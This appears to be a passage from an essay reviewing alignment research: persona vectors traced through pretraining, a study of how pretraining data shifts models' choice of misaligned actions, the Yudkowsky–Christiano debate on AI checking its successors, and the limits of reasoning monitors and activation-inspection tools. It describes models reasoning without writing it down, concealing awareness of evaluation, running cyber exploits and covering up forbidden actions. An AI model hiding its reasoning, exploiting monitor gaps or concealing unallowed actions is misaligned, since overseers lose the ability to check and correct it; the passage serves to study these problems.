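Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for traits such as evil and sycophancy in 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters. They prompted each checkpoint to describe what an evil character would do, and then a harmless one. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages of the model's internal activity:

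persona vector = (average activity for the evil character) − (average activity for the harmless one)

Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activity makes its output more evil. In one set of tests, this raised the average score for evil from 1.6 to about 14 on a scale of 100. The researchers found working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, and these vectors still affected the finished chat model. Such vectors may have existed even earlier, but the method only works once the model can write coherent text.

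The early vectors only roughly matched those from the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (identical directions would have a similarity of 1). The evil trait was close to its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. The results were broadly similar for Apertus, another open model, although its evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version.

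A model can have a vector for evil without being evil. A novelist who can write a convincing murderer has some representation of murderous motives, and a model that predicts human text needs one too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarizes the persona selection account, in which a model learns many characters in pretraining and later training draws out and refines one of them as the assistant. On this account, an overseer who finds the vector early learns which characters are available, but not which one the model will play when the stakes are high.

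Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured something closer to a disposition. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed in what their pretraining data contained about AI, then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, such as one where an AI designs its own successor. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning. The synthetic documents in the pretraining data covered scenarios like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

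| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A random network would choose the misaligned action about half the time, since the researchers presented the options in both orders. A rate of 45% is close to that, so by itself it is weak evidence of a disposition, but 9% can't be noise. The extra documents made up only about 1% of the training data. So something that affects the model's choices had formed before fine-tuning began.

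The effect also lasted after Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same fine-tuning. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. But early training did not fully determine the outcome. The model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. And when the researchers added the aligned documents only in the last 1% of base training, the misalignment rate after fine-tuning was 15.2%, not much worse than the 13.2% from including them throughout. A disposition measured near the end of pretraining could still change before pretraining finishes, so an early check is not conclusive.

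The experiment used simple two-option questions and one training run for each kind of data. A model that picks the aligned option when answering a question may not act that way when it has real options, and a deceptive model would also have reason to pick it. A model's tendency to pick aligned options can therefore be measured long before fine-tuning, but these measurements are not reliable enough for the check that a handover requires.

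### The first system capable enough to help

Many plans rely on AI systems to help check their successors. In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an AI able to do this would already need to be very capable. He compared the problem to a person with an IQ of 100 trying to build an aligned person with an IQ of 140, which he said they couldn't do even in a thousand years. He thought the first useful system would therefore be "very smart and dangerous," and that "gradient descent is not smart enough to align that base case."

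On this account, the base case that matters is the first capable agent, not the harmless random network. Gradient descent has no intentions, but Yudkowsky argued that this doesn't make the resulting system do what its trainers wanted. He expected the learned behavior to match the training data in most places and depart from it in strange ways in others, as happens when a slightly altered photograph fools an image classifier. A system with such flaws would then evaluate its successors. ALBA's human starting point wouldn't avoid this, because gradient descent still has to produce the first capable agent.

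Christiano agreed that the AI trained by gradient descent has to work, and said he did not expect everything to turn out well merely because an AI took over the training. But he argued that the trained system only has to avoid failures that nobody could recover from, and can keep a very wide margin around them, rather than match human intentions exactly. He hoped that this would be much easier to learn than a complicated boundary between good and bad behavior.

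Christiano also disputed that the method must work on the first attempt, since developers can experiment on smaller systems whose failures aren't catastrophic. He compared the goal to a cryptography library, which takes work to get right but can then stay secure against faster computers by using larger keys. He put the chance that alignment scales this way at more than one third, and estimated that Yudkowsky put the chance that it doesn't at more than 90%.

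Another participant objected that an AI that checks other AIs well on average might still fail on the one that matters. Christiano replied that about half of the checker's work would be to verify the current agent, again and again as training changed it, so a checker that kept failing on that agent would also fail on average. He added that if nobody can train a system to do this task, the approach fails anyway.

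Christiano's reply works only if someone notices when the checker wrongly passes a bad agent, because otherwise no one can train the checker to do better. A capable agent might prevent people from noticing, so his case is strongest while the agent is still too weak to hide anything, which is the overlap that the handover condition requires. Yudkowsky in effect denied that this overlap would exist, because he thought a system good enough to check others would already be dangerous.

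### How far current inspection tools can be trusted

A network's written reasoning is the easiest place to look for bad intentions, but it is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Growing capability has therefore been weakening this check as well as the argument that a network is safe because it is unable to do harm.

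The alternative is to inspect the network's internal activity directly. A promising tool for this is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns a snapshot of the network's activity into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this.

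A check of disposition needs this kind of hidden information. However, the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the auditors confirmed their findings by other methods. Both language models start as copies of the network under inspection. A copy of a random network couldn't write a description, so the tool can't be used at the start of the network's training. Later in training, the overseer depends on a modified copy of the model it is supposed to judge, which is a form of Hubinger's recursion problem.

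Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect internal activity, because written reasoning may become harder to monitor. These tools are still under development. His team has moved from trying to explain networks completely toward work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change by late 2025, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These shifts make it less likely that developers will soon have the overseer Hubinger described, which becomes confident about a model only if the model's workings are transparent.

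AI systems can already do some kinds of harm. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. For harms of this kind, neither the argument that a model cannot do harm nor the argument that it would not is enough for current models.
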